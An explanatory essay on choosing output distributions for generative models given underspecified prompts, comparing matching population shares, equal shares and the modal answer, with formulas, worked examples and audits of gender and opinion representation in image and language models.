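# Should generative models match the population, give equal shares, or give the most common answer?

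## The choice: match the population, give equal shares, or give the most common answer

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images or other media from a request, called a prompt. Many prompts are underspecified, meaning that they leave open an attribute or opinion that the output must show. For example, a user who asks an image model for "a CEO" has not given the person's sex, age or skin colour, but the picture will show all three. Similarly, a user who asks a language model to write down one voter's opinion of a contested policy has not specified what that opinion is.

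Any one response fills the gap in one way. If the user runs the same prompt a thousand times, the responses form an output distribution, meaning how often each possible answer appears. People disagree about what that distribution ought to be. Three targets compete:

- *Matching*: answers appear in the proportions of some stated population. If 10% of chief executives are women, 10% of the pictures show women.
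- *Equal shares*: every group or answer appears equally often, whatever its share of the population. Much of the technical literature calls this demographic parity, or the uniform target.
- *The modal answer*: the model gives the population's single most common answer every time.

A fourth view rejects any fixed default and would have the model show the range of answers, or let the user choose.

### Why the gap is always there

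Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that any description of reasonable length omits much of what a picture must contain. A prompt for a man counting money in a car leaves out the currency and which side the steering wheel is on. A prompt for a woman eating breakfast beside her pet leaves out what counts as breakfast, which varies from country to country. A longer prompt specifies more details but still leaves others for the model to fill in. Most of these gaps are harmless, because few people care about details like which carpet is under the breakfast table. The dispute is about gaps that the model fills by choosing a kind of person or a side in an argument.

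Language models are a little less constrained by this choice than image models, because they can answer a policy question by listing several views. An image model can't do the equivalent in a clear portrait of one person, although Hutchinson and colleagues propose deliberately ambiguous pictures as one solution.

A developer who never chooses an output distribution still gets one from training. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran four neutral prompts 400 times each on two commercial image models and labelled the faces with analysis software. For "a person", OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 64% of the time and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew men 1% of the time. Changing the wording to "someone" lowered the OpenAI model's share of men to 27.5%. Men make up about half of humanity, so matching the population and giving equal shares both call for roughly 50% men,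 which neither model produced. Balestri does not claim that either company intended its figure.

### How a model comes to have a distribution

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose the answer to a question is a single token, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "unsure" 0.1. Over 1,000 runs, the user will get about 600 yeses, 300 noes and 100 unsures.

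A setting called temperature changes these probabilities before the software draws a token. The model computes a raw score for each token, and the software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between scores, so the most likely token is drawn more often, and almost every time when the temperature is close to zero. Higher temperatures shrink the gaps and make the probabilities more even.

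Users of some recent models can no longer change the temperature, so the developer decides how much randomness everyone gets. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Anthropic's model now ignores any temperature customers send. It gives the same warning for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that the model rejected a temperature of 0.2 and accepts only the default of 1.

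Many image models are diffusion models, which get their randomness from the noise they start with. They remove that noise in steps until a picture is left. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a second model to read the internal state of one such system, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, partway through its 28 steps. They asked it about details the prompt had left out, such as the colour of the letter in a picture of "capital letter a". Scene layout and lighting were already fairly legible at step 6, while clothing, hair and colour became much more legible later. The unspecified details therefore form during generation, from the starting noise and the associations learned in training, so different noise can produce a picture of a different person.

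### Ten chief executives and a split survey

Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, illustrate the choice with the prompt "Generate ten pictures of CEOs". They put women at approximately 10% of the chief executives of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The share had risen to about 11% by June 2026, according to Lake (2026), in *Women run a record 11% of Fortune 500 companies in 2026*, but this example uses 10% to keep the arithmetic simple. Matching the population gives one woman in the ten pictures, equal shares give five, and the most common answer gives none.

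The 10% comes from a small and unusual set of companies. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses US labour statistics for the same job title, in which women are 31% of chief executives, so matching would then call for three women in ten. "Match the population" is an incomplete instruction until someone names the reference population, meaning the population whose proportions serve as the standard.

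Suppose a survey asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and 60% of people answer yes, 30% no and 10% "only at rush hour". A user then asks a language model to pick one of the three answers. Over 100 runs, a model that matches the population answers yes 60 times, no 30 times and "only at rush hour" 10 times. A model that gives equal shares picks each answer about 33 times. A model that gives the most common answer says yes all 100 times.

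### The three targets on one scale

These look like three unrelated policies, but a single formula produces all of them. Take each answer's share of the population, raise it to a power *a*, and divide by the total so that the results again add up to 1:

```
new share of answer i  =  p_i^a / (p_1^a + p_2^a + ... + p_n^a)
```

With *a* = 1, the shares stay the same, so the model matches the population. With *a* = 0, every share becomes 1 before the division, so all answers get equal shares. As *a* grows, the share of the most common answer approaches 100%. For example, squaring the survey shares (*a* = 2) turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives about 78%, 20% and 2%.

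| Power *a* | Temperature | Survey: yes / no / rush hour only | CEOs: men / women | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 33 / 33 / 33 | 50 / 50 | equal shares |
| 0.5 | 2 | 47 / 33 / 19 | 75 / 25 | |
| 1 | 1 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 90 / 10 | matching |
| 2 | 0.5 | 78 / 20 / 2 | 99 / 1 | |
| 5 | 0.2 | 97 / 3 / 0 | 100 / 0 | |
| very large | near 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 | modal answer |

(Percentages, rounded.)

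The unnamed rows are usable targets too. A designer who thinks 10% women is too few and 50% too many could set *a* to 0.5 and get 25%. The scale also continues below zero, where the rarer answer becomes the more common one. At *a* = −1, 90% of the chief executives are women. Richter and colleagues describe a standard of this kind, substantive equality, which deliberately over-represents a disadvantaged group. In their example, all ten pictures show women.

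The same scale can describe how far a model exaggerates. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a finding by Seshadri and colleagues that the prompt "engineer" yielded about 10% women from a model whose training set had 25%. Researchers call it amplification when outputs are more skewed towards the majority than the training data. Men outnumbered women three to one in the training set and about nine to one in the outputs. Nine is three squared, so the model behaved as if *a* were set to 2.

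The temperature column follows from how the software uses the scores. A token's raw score is the logarithm of its probability, give or take a constant, and dividing a logarithm by *T* has the same effect as raising the probability to the power 1/*T*. Temperature is therefore 1/*a*, provided that the model's probabilities at temperature 1 equal the population's shares. (The answer must also be a single token, because in a longer answer the software rescales the odds afresh at every step.)

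Adjusting the temperature won't necessarily give a model the population's shares if it starts from different ones. For example, if a model answers the survey question 95/4/1, a temperature of about 3.45 lowers yes to 60%, but it puts the other two answers at 24% and 16% instead of 30% and 10%. If the model's most likely answer is one that most people reject, no temperature will move it out of first place, because the formula with a positive *a* never changes the ranking.

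Total variation distance is a common measure of how far a model's distribution of answers is from its target. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares for each answer. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have no answer in common. Between the survey's 60/30/10 and equal shares, the differences are 26.7, 3.3 and 23.3 percentage points. Half their sum is 26.7 points, or 0.27, which means that 27% of the responses would have to change for one distribution to become the other.

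On this measure, the most common answer is 0.40 from the survey population, further than equal shares. For the chief executives, equal shares are further away, at 0.40 from the 90/10 population, compared with only 0.10 for ten men out of ten. When one group dominates, a developer can therefore report a small distance for a model that never shows the minority.

At least one published score measures how evenly outputs are spread across classes, not how far they are from a population. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) uses Shannon entropy, scaled so that 0 means every image falls in one class and 1 means a uniform distribution. A model that drew 90% of chief executives as men and one that drew 90% as women would both score about 0.47.

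### Facts, attributes and opinions

Some prompts have several possible outputs but need no target distribution. In *Position*, a roadmap for AI systems that serve people with differing values, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.

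When a question has a correct answer, the model should give it, regardless of how popular that answer is. If 60% of people believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a model that matched the population would name Sydney 60% of the time, and a model that gave the most common answer would be wrong every time.

Pictures can also have correct answers. When Google's Gemini put indigenous people in German Second World War uniforms, people objected because there are records of who wore them. OpenAI tests for this kind of error separately from variety. For prompts such as "the founding fathers", it expects no variation, and the GPT-4o image model produced the expected attributes 97% of the time.

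The CEO prompt differs because the person in the picture does not exist. The population has a base rate of 10%, but there is no fact about this particular executive that a picture could get wrong. Someone who calls nine men in ten pictures "accurate" is describing the set. The base rate can show that a set is unrepresentative, but we need a further argument to decide whether it should be representative. Richter and colleagues make the same point when they accept the statistic and leave open whether reproducing it is desirable.

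The base rate matters even less for opinions, because it measures how many people hold a view, and 60% support for a road charge is weak evidence that the charge is a good idea. The choice between answering in a 60/30/10 split, in equal thirds, or with yes every time arises only when a user asks for a view, such as whether the city should introduce the charge. If the user asks what share of residents favour it, the correct answer is 60% on every run.

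### One picture and a million pictures

Most users see only one of the many outputs that a target distribution describes. Nobody can tell from a single picture of a male executive whether the model matches the population, gives equal shares or always draws men.

Ten pictures are often too few to distinguish a model that matches the population from one that gives the most common answer. The counts of one, five and none in the CEO example are averages, and actual counts can vary by chance. If each picture has an independent 10% chance of showing a woman, a batch of ten has about a 35% chance of containing no women (0.9 to the tenth power). About a third of the users of a perfectly matching model would therefore see ten men, just as they would if the model always gave the most common answer. The chance of a matching model producing only men doesn't fall below one in twenty until the batch reaches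 29 pictures.

Gupta and Brown generated 100 images for each pairing of an occupation with a model. When the true share is near half, that still leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and with 20 images the margin is about 22 points. These arguments often reach the public as screenshots of a handful of results, which are weak evidence unless the outputs are extreme.

A designer could remove some of this chance by fixing the count within each batch, so that every set of ten contains exactly one woman. The output distribution over many runs would still be 90/10, but no user would see a set with ten men or three women.

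When a prompt asks for a group of people, a single picture can include some of the variety. In OpenAI's March 2025 tests of the GPT-4o image model, prompts for one person gave 79% men, and prompts for groups, such as three construction workers, gave 56%. These percentages pool many prompts. When OpenAI ran each single-person prompt 20 times, 54% of the prompts gave the same gender every time. A model can therefore produce 79% men across a set of prompts while being nearly all-or-nothing on most of them, so the output distribution that matters is the one for each prompt. These figures describe only that model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a later system, reports none of this kind.

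No single user can see the effect of this choice, but it determines what society as a whole receives. If a million people each ask for one picture of a CEO, matching the population produces about 900,000 men and 100,000 women, equal shares produce half a million of each, and the most common answer produces a million men. In the road-charge example, if a million people each asked once, the most common answer would give them all a yes. Each person would get a reasonable opinion, but the views of 40% of the public would be missing. Researchers at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, looked for diversity across a set of images when they ran "a successful person" 20 times on OpenAI's older DALL·E. They expected the set to be diverse, since no one portrait could be, but got pictures of young white men in business dress.

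Researchers who audit image models against labour statistics, such as Naik and Nushi, use matching the population as their standard. Smith and colleagues record that two 2023 papers, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Hall and colleagues, set an explicit uniform target. The modal answer appeals to designers who want the same behaviour every time. Sorensen and colleagues, who describe matching as one of three kinds of pluralism, grant that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. OpenAI comes closest to the fourth view. It denies that any single balance of characteristics is correct and points users to personalisation settings and more explicit prompts.

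## The case for matching the population

Supporters of matching care more about the full set of pictures a model produces than about any single picture. People who see many portraits of chief executives will form an impression of who runs companies. If 10% of chief executives are women, showing women in 10% of the portraits makes that impression correct. Richter and colleagues' review of the field found that researchers who use labour statistics as their standard treat any deviation from them as bias and rarely justify that choice.

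Matching also represents each group in proportion to its size. Giving only the most common answer hides minorities, and equal shares give a view with 1% support as much space as a view with 90%. Sorensen and colleagues add that the usual ways of training on human preferences fit an "average" person and treat disagreement as noise. They regard it as information that a model should keep.

The argument is strongest when a model stands in for people. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that social scientists now use language models to simulate economic games, preliminary user studies and marketing interviews. Suppose a researcher tests the road-charge survey on 1,000 simulated residents before paying to survey real ones. The researcher wants to know how opinion divides, and only a matching model would reproduce the real split.

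### The definition

Sorensen and colleagues call this target distributional pluralism. They define it for a model M, a prompt x and a reference population G. The model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if it is as likely to give any response y as the population is:

```
P_M(y | x)  =  P_G(y | x)     for every response y
```

They call such a model well calibrated to the population, which is an unusual use of the word. Calibration usually compares predictions with what happens. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time. Here the model's answers are compared with what people say, whether or not they are right.

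Nobody knows the population's shares exactly. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) therefore ask only that a model's shares approximately match an estimate of the population's. A poll of 1,000 people that finds 30% against a road charge has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so tuning a model more finely than that makes little sense.

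### Why pretraining leans towards matching

Language models learn to predict text during pretraining, and the way pretraining scores their predictions pushes them towards matching the population.

Answers to the road-charge survey split 60/30/10. A model's log score for a randomly chosen person is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that person's answer. The score is always zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The table gives the average log score for four models. For comparison, the last column shows how often each model would guess correctly.

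| Model's shares: yes / no / rush hour only | Average log score | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 (matching) | −0.90 | 46% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 (equal shares) | −1.10 | 33% |
| 95 / 4 / 1 | −1.46 | 58% |
| 100 / 0 / 0 (modal answer) | minus infinity | 60% |

Matching has the best log score, and this holds for any set of shares. Write p for the population's shares and q for the model's, and suppose that every answer has at least some support. The average log score is

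```
S(q)  =  p_1 log q_1 + p_2 log q_2 + ... + p_n log q_n
```

To compare any q with the matching choice, subtract S(p):

```
S(q) − S(p)  =  sum of p_i log(q_i / p_i)
             ≤  sum of p_i (q_i / p_i − 1)
             =  (sum of q_i) − (sum of p_i)
             =  1 − 1  =  0
```

The second line holds because log t is never greater than t − 1. The two are equal only when t = 1, so the model reaches the maximum only if q_i = p_i for every answer.

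The 95/4/1 model shows why this works. Adding a little probability to an answer raises the score in proportion to p_i/q_i, which is 0.30/0.04, or 7.5, for "no" and 0.60/0.95, or about 0.6, for "yes". Moving a little probability from "yes" to "no" therefore adds much more to the score than it takes away. Moving probability toward answers with higher ratios keeps raising the score until all the ratios are equal, which happens when the model's shares match the population's.

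The models rank differently in the last column of the table. If the grader counts correct guesses, the best policy is to say yes every time. Any reward that assigns a fixed value to each answer also favors repeating one answer, because the model scores highest by always giving the answer with the highest value. The target the model learns therefore depends on how it is scored.

The loss used in pretraining, called cross-entropy, is the log score with its sign flipped. For each token in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Sorensen and colleagues infer that if internet users answer the same question many times in the training text, the model learns to give each answer in proportion to how often it appears. They expect later training to weaken this match, because its objective doesn't train the model to reproduce those proportions.

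The tendency is limited because the population it reflects is whoever wrote the text, weighted by how much they wrote. The model also learns from a question's context, so the same words should produce different shares of answers on a motorists' forum and a cycling forum. Sorensen and colleagues add that training repeatedly on the same text can distort the result.

### Measuring the match for opinions

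The standard tests for opinions date from 2023, so their results describe models that are now several generations old. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built the OpinionQA benchmark from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked thousands of Americans. They recorded the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs assigned to each answer letter, then compared those probabilities with the survey shares for the whole country and for 60 demographic groups.

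Total variation distance would have been a poor measure here, because many survey answers have an order. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away, and a model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away, yet both have a total variation distance of 1. Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance instead, which counts how much probability has to move and how many steps it has to go. Their score for each question is

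```
1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (number of answers − 1)
```

and they average it over all the questions. The first model in the example scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

None of the nine models represented Americans well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the national distribution than any model was. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Models trained on human feedback mostly did worse than models that had only been pretrained, as expected from the log-score argument. One of the feedback-trained models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer and gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%. Every model represented the views of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

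In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries. Their benchmark, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each of two distributions with the average of the two. This measure ignores the order of the answer options. The answers of the Anthropic model they tested were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

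On some questions, the model also put far too much probability on one answer. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers towards that country's, but could move them too far. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, but only about 31% of Russians chose that answer.

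Sorensen and colleagues tested their claim about pretraining on GlobalOpinionQA. On the same Jensen-Shannon measure, where lower means closer, five pretrained models were 0.36 to 0.43 away from American respondents. Their post-trained versions were further away in every case, at 0.41 to 0.56. These results support the theory about the direction of the effect, but the effect was weak. American and Japanese respondents were only 0.26 apart, so even the best pretrained model was further from Americans than the Japanese were.

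Newer work has extended the method and exposed some of its flaws. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies an OpinionQA-style score to public opinion in Asia, alongside two other distance measures. Sorensen and colleagues had left open whether a model trained on survey shares would match the population on questions it had not seen. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* reports that such training carries over imperfectly to new questions in the same domain. Its tests cover political opinions and the game show *Family Feud*, in which players guess the most popular answers to a survey.

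However, a model can score well without knowing anything about the population. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) ranks 66 countries and regions by how closely their World Values Survey answers agree with the percentages stated by OLMo 3.1, an open-weight model. Mongolia comes second because opinion there is spread almost evenly over the available answers. If a country splits 30/25/25/20 on a question, a model that gives every answer 25% has a total variation distance of only 0.05.

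The same flaw may have affected OpinionQA. In Santurkar and colleagues' results by income and political ideology, ada, one of OpenAI's smallest and weakest models at the time, scores highest for all ten groups. It seems unlikely that ada had learned the most about Americans' opinions. A weak model that spreads its probability widely would get this result, although these scores can't confirm that ada did so.

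Wu and Bodhwani describe two more ways in which a good average can hide a bad match:

- *Errors that cancel.* Two equally large groups support a proposal at 80% and 20%. A model that swaps them gets 50% overall, which is exactly right, while its total variation distance from each group is 0.6.
- *A missing minority.* People split 70/20/10 and the model answers 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, but one person in ten has vanished.

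The log score would detect the missing minority, because it is minus infinity when a model gives zero probability to an answer that people give. Anyone who values matching because it protects minorities should report the log score, or at least the number of missing answers, alongside the overall distance.

### Measuring the match for pictures and personas

For occupations, researchers usually generate many pictures of a job and subtract the real share of women from the share in the pictures. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, did this for 43 occupations with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 came within 5 percentage points of the official share of women for eight occupations, and Stable Diffusion did so for seven. DALL·E 2 generated almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, and no Black workers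 in 72% of the occupations.

Later versions of Stable Diffusion did not fix this. Gupta and Brown tested four versions on 20 occupations and found that the average share of women was 20 to 31 percentage points below the US figures. The newest version, SD 3 Medium, had the smallest gap, and the version just before it had the largest. Women are 48% of American scientists in the official category but only 1% to 18% of the scientists the four versions drew.

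Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, ran a broader test of commercial systems, including models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI, in July 2025. The test used 25 prompts for each of three types of job:

| Type of job | Men in US labour data | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81% | 93% |
| No strong stereotype | 50% | 68% |
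| Stereotypically female | 17% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes, but the last row does not fit. If the models only exaggerated existing majorities, they would draw fewer than 17% men in stereotypically female jobs. With the power formula, a value of *a* of about 1.8 takes 81% to 93%. The same value would leave jobs with an even split at 50% and take 17% down to about 6%. The pictures showed more men than that in both cases, so the models seem to have exaggerated stereotypes and also favoured men in general. (This is a rough calculation, because it treats each type of job as if it were one job.)

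*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) also reports mixed results. On average, the five image models it tested drew a higher share of men than the US workforce has. In jobs where most workers are women, the Flux models more often overstated the female majority, while the Stable Diffusion models more often understated it.

The results in Contreras's test varied a lot by model. Men made up 73% of the people drawn by Recraft V3 and 52% of those drawn by Google's Imagen 4. Imagen 4's total is close to the labour data's average of about 49% men across the 75 jobs, but each model drew only one picture per prompt, so that total can't be used to distinguish matching the population from giving the most common answer. Contreras also works for the company that makes the test, and used language models to look up the labour figures.

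*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a woman for 11 of 67 occupations. In seven of those 11, most American workers are women.

Language models show the same kind of gap when they invent people. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked four models for more than 1.5 million worker profiles across 41 US occupations. Each request was independent, so the models could not balance one profile against another. The models mostly gave each occupation a single gender, and they made nearly all the housekeepers Hispanic. Across the profiles, White workers were 31 percentage points below their real share and Black workers 9 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers 12.

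Their method separates a general preference for a group from exaggeration, which Contreras's figures mix together. They fit a line that predicts the model's share of a group in each occupation from the real share, with both shares converted to log odds. A general preference moves the whole line up or down, and exaggeration makes it steeper. For two groups, the slope equals the power *a*. A slope of 1 with no shift is matching, and a slope above 1 is exaggeration. Developers can see which error to correct from an audit that reports both the slope and the shift, but not from one that reports only an average gap.

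### Popular falsehoods and harmful opinions

The most serious objection to matching is that it repeats bad beliefs in proportion to their popularity. Suppose 10% of people believe that a safe vaccine is dangerous. If a matching model were asked about the vaccine a million times, about 100,000 of its answers would contain a false warning. A user who asked five times would have about a 41% chance of getting the warning at least once.

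Part of the reply is that matching was never meant for questions with correct answers, such as whether the vaccine is safe. This does not help with harmful opinions that no fact can refute, such as the view that members of some minority should not hold public office. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a matching model would voice such views as often as people hold them, and suggest limiting it to a window of reasonable answers. The developer removes the answers outside the window and rescales the rest:

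```
new share of answer i  =  p_i / (total share of all reasonable answers)
```

If opinion divides 55/35/10 and the last answer is unreasonable, the model leaves it out and gives the other two 61% and 39% of the time. The filter that removes unreasonable answers has to be reliable. Without it, a million queries would produce about 100,000 of them, and a filter that catches 99 of every 100 would still let 1,000 through.

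It also matters who sets the minimum level of support an answer needs. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer, a belief held by 10% of people could pass on popularity alone, while a well-supported view held by 2% could fail a minimum-support rule. To exclude harmful answers, the developer has to judge evidence and morality, and Sorensen and colleagues allow additional restrictions such as safety. This remedy is workable, but it gives up one attraction of matching, which was that the developer could rely on the population's figures without anyone having to judge the answers.

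The floor would be a mistake in simulations. A health agency that tests a vaccine campaign on simulated citizens needs 10% of them to distrust the vaccine if 10% of the real population does. Developers therefore need to be able to turn the floor on for advice and off for research. Santurkar and colleagues similarly distinguish measuring opinions from endorsing them. They offer OpinionQA to detect misrepresentation but warn developers not to optimise blindly for its scores, because a model that matched people perfectly would also reproduce their prejudices.

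### Different answers on different calls

A matching model often contradicts itself. If a user asks it twice for a view on the road charge, the chance of getting the same answer both times is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%. Such inconsistency would be a fault in a customer-service assistant, which is one of the tightly controlled uses that Sorensen and colleagues exempt from matching.

For other uses, a developer could draw one answer for each user and reuse it. Each user would get a consistent view, and the shares across all users would still match the population. But a user assigned "no" would keep getting "no" and might never learn that most people disagree.

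Keeping answers consistent between questions is harder. Suppose the same half of a city supports both a road charge and new bus lanes. A model that matches each question separately will produce a supporter of the charge who opposes the bus lanes a quarter of the time, although no such resident exists. It would still get a perfect score on a benchmark that checks one question at a time. To avoid these impossible combinations, the developer has to draw all of a person's opinions together instead of drawing each answer separately. This is essential for simulations, because researchers often want to know which opinions go together.

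### Presenting an unjust status quo as normal

Critics also object that the population's proportions may result from unfairness. If women are 10% of chief executives partly because companies discriminated against them, a model that draws 10% women makes the result of discrimination look natural. Van der Linden and colleagues, who use labour statistics as their baseline, warn that matching them "can naturalize inequities" and that the statistics are a description of the world, not an ideal for it.

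Richter and colleagues borrow a distinction from Evans and colleagues between truthful and honest output. Output is truthful when it corresponds to facts about the world, and honest when it faithfully reflects what the model has learned from its training data. Fairness is a separate standard and may conflict with both. Suppose 10% of chief executives are women, but an image model has learned from a lopsided set of photographs that 2% are. Drawing 2% women would be honest and drawing 10% would be truthful, but neither would necessarily be fair.

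Supporters of matching have two replies. The first is that showing more balance than exists can also do harm. Van der Linden and colleagues note that output which makes segregated jobs look more balanced can obscure deeper disparities. Someone who sees images in which half the chief executives are women may conclude that the problem is solved. Public preference gives this reply some support, since most participants in the experiment by Richter and colleagues wanted pictures close to what they believed were the real proportions. But Richter and colleagues say that such preferences don't settle what is ethically right.

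The other, more practical reply is that many image models are further from equality than the world is, so matching would often increase the number of women. If Stable Diffusion matched the US figures, about 48% of its scientists would be women instead of 18% or fewer. Equal shares would require 50%, which is nearly the same correction. The two targets differ much more in jobs such as firefighting, where women are 8% of American workers. Matching would produce 8 women in 100 pictures of firefighters, compared with 50 under equal shares, and labour statistics can't establish which target is right.

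## The case for equal shares

Supporters of equal shares object that labour statistics may reflect past discrimination. Women are 8% of American firefighters, and a model that matches that figure repeats any past exclusion in new pictures. The firefighters it draws are imaginary, so a model that draws a woman half the time isn't wrong about any real person.

A default picture may also shape whom people expect to find in a job. In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) hope that showing both men and women in jobs dominated by one sex will encourage young people to follow their interests. Only experiments on viewers can confirm that effect.

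In *Generative Discrimination*, Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) describe a harm that occurs even if nobody's beliefs change. Users whose group never appears are constantly reminded that the designers did not have them in mind. European non-discrimination law mostly requires a "particular disadvantage", such as a refused loan, and a series of images of male chief executives does not cause one. Hacker and colleagues want the law to recognise the harm anyway. They borrow the reasoning of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that segregated schools were unequal even if their buildings and teachers were equally good, though they say they are not equating the two injuries. Their argument is strong against a model that always draws men, but weaker against one that matches the population, because that model does show women as chief executives,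 about one time in ten.

Courts would also need a standard to compare a model with. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that generative AI makes the majority's culture its statistical default, while discrimination law works by comparing a practice with a neutral baseline. Equal shares would at least give courts a number to check a model's outputs against.

The case is easiest to make where there are no statistics to match. If there is no reason to favour one group, treating them all alike seems the obvious rule. In their review of the field, Richter and colleagues found that studies using equal shares typically look beyond occupations, at things like facial expressions, for which no official figures exist. One of these studies, by Cho and colleagues, measures how far a model's pictures are from 50% for each gender and 10% for each skin tone. A supporter of matching could still use the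 shares in the general population, which are nearly equal for sex but far from equal for ethnicity.

### A guarantee against the worst case

Equal shares also have a mathematical defence, which uses the same log score as the case for matching. Matching gets the best average score when the designer knows how often each answer will be needed. If the designer has no idea, and wants to limit the damage when the needed answer is the one the model gives least often, equal shares are the best choice.

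If the model gives answer i with probability q_i, its log loss when a user needs that answer is −log q_i. The worst case is the answer with the smallest probability:

```
worst-case loss  =  max over i of (−log q_i)  =  −log(smallest q_i)
```

The n probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 1/n. The worst-case loss is therefore at least log n. It equals log n only when every answer gets an equal share, 1/n.

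The table applies this to the road-charge survey, where opinion splits 60/30/10.

| Model's shares: yes / no / rush hour only | Loss if "yes" is needed | Loss if "no" is needed | Loss if "rush hour only" is needed | Average loss in this city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 (matching) | 0.51 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 (equal shares) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 95 / 4 / 1 | 0.05 | 3.22 | 4.61 | 1.46 |
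| 100 / 0 / 0 (modal answer) | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Equal shares cut the worst loss from 2.30 to 1.10. In exchange, the average loss rises by 0.20 if the survey is right.

This proof assumes total ignorance, but designers usually know something. Suppose they know only that "rush hour only" has at most 10% support. A 45/45/10 split then gives the best guarantee, an average loss of at most 0.95 in any such city. Equal shares would still have an average loss of 1.10. In general, the safest choice is the most even distribution that the evidence allows, which is equal shares when there is no evidence and matching when designers know exactly how often each answer will be needed.

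So the derivation supports equal shares for "a happy person" but offers little support for them for "a CEO", unless the people asking need something other than a reflection of the labour market. Sometimes they do. For example, a teacher making a careers leaflet for a girls' school needs a woman in the picture, regardless of how many chief executives are women.

A user who regenerates pictures of a chief executive until a woman appears waits for ten pictures on average under matching and two under equal shares. For a user who needs a man, the averages are 1.1 and two. If one user in ten needs a woman, both targets average two pictures per user, so equal shares remove the long wait without raising the average. (The lowest possible average is 1.6 pictures, at 75% men and 25% women.) Users can avoid the wait by typing "woman", so the argument applies only when they don't think to do so or when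 software writes the prompt for them.

### Equal shares and deliberate over-representation

Equal shares stop at 50%, while substantive equality goes past it in favour of a disadvantaged group. Richter and colleagues mention two philosophical defences of affirmative action that could justify this. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that affirmative action compensates people for exclusion, and Thomas Nagel argues that it serves the common good without seriously violating justice. The compensation argument applies poorly to pictures, since a woman passed over for promotion gains little when a model draws an imaginary woman in the job. The common-good argument applies better, but it depends on the pictures having good effects.

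A designer can apply equal shares with a list of groups, but substantive equality also requires deciding which groups are disadvantaged and when to stop favouring them. For example, men are a minority among nurses, and equal shares would make half of the generated nurses men. Whether substantive equality should make that share higher depends on whether being a minority in nursing is a disadvantage.

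Defenders of strict equal shares as the right answer everywhere are hard to find. Friedrich and colleagues define fairness as parity and aim for 50/50 in their tests. But they also write that temporary over-representation "can be desired", for example in advertisements, and state that they don't argue for any specific proportion. Their method accepts whatever proportions the user sets, including a country's occupational statistics.

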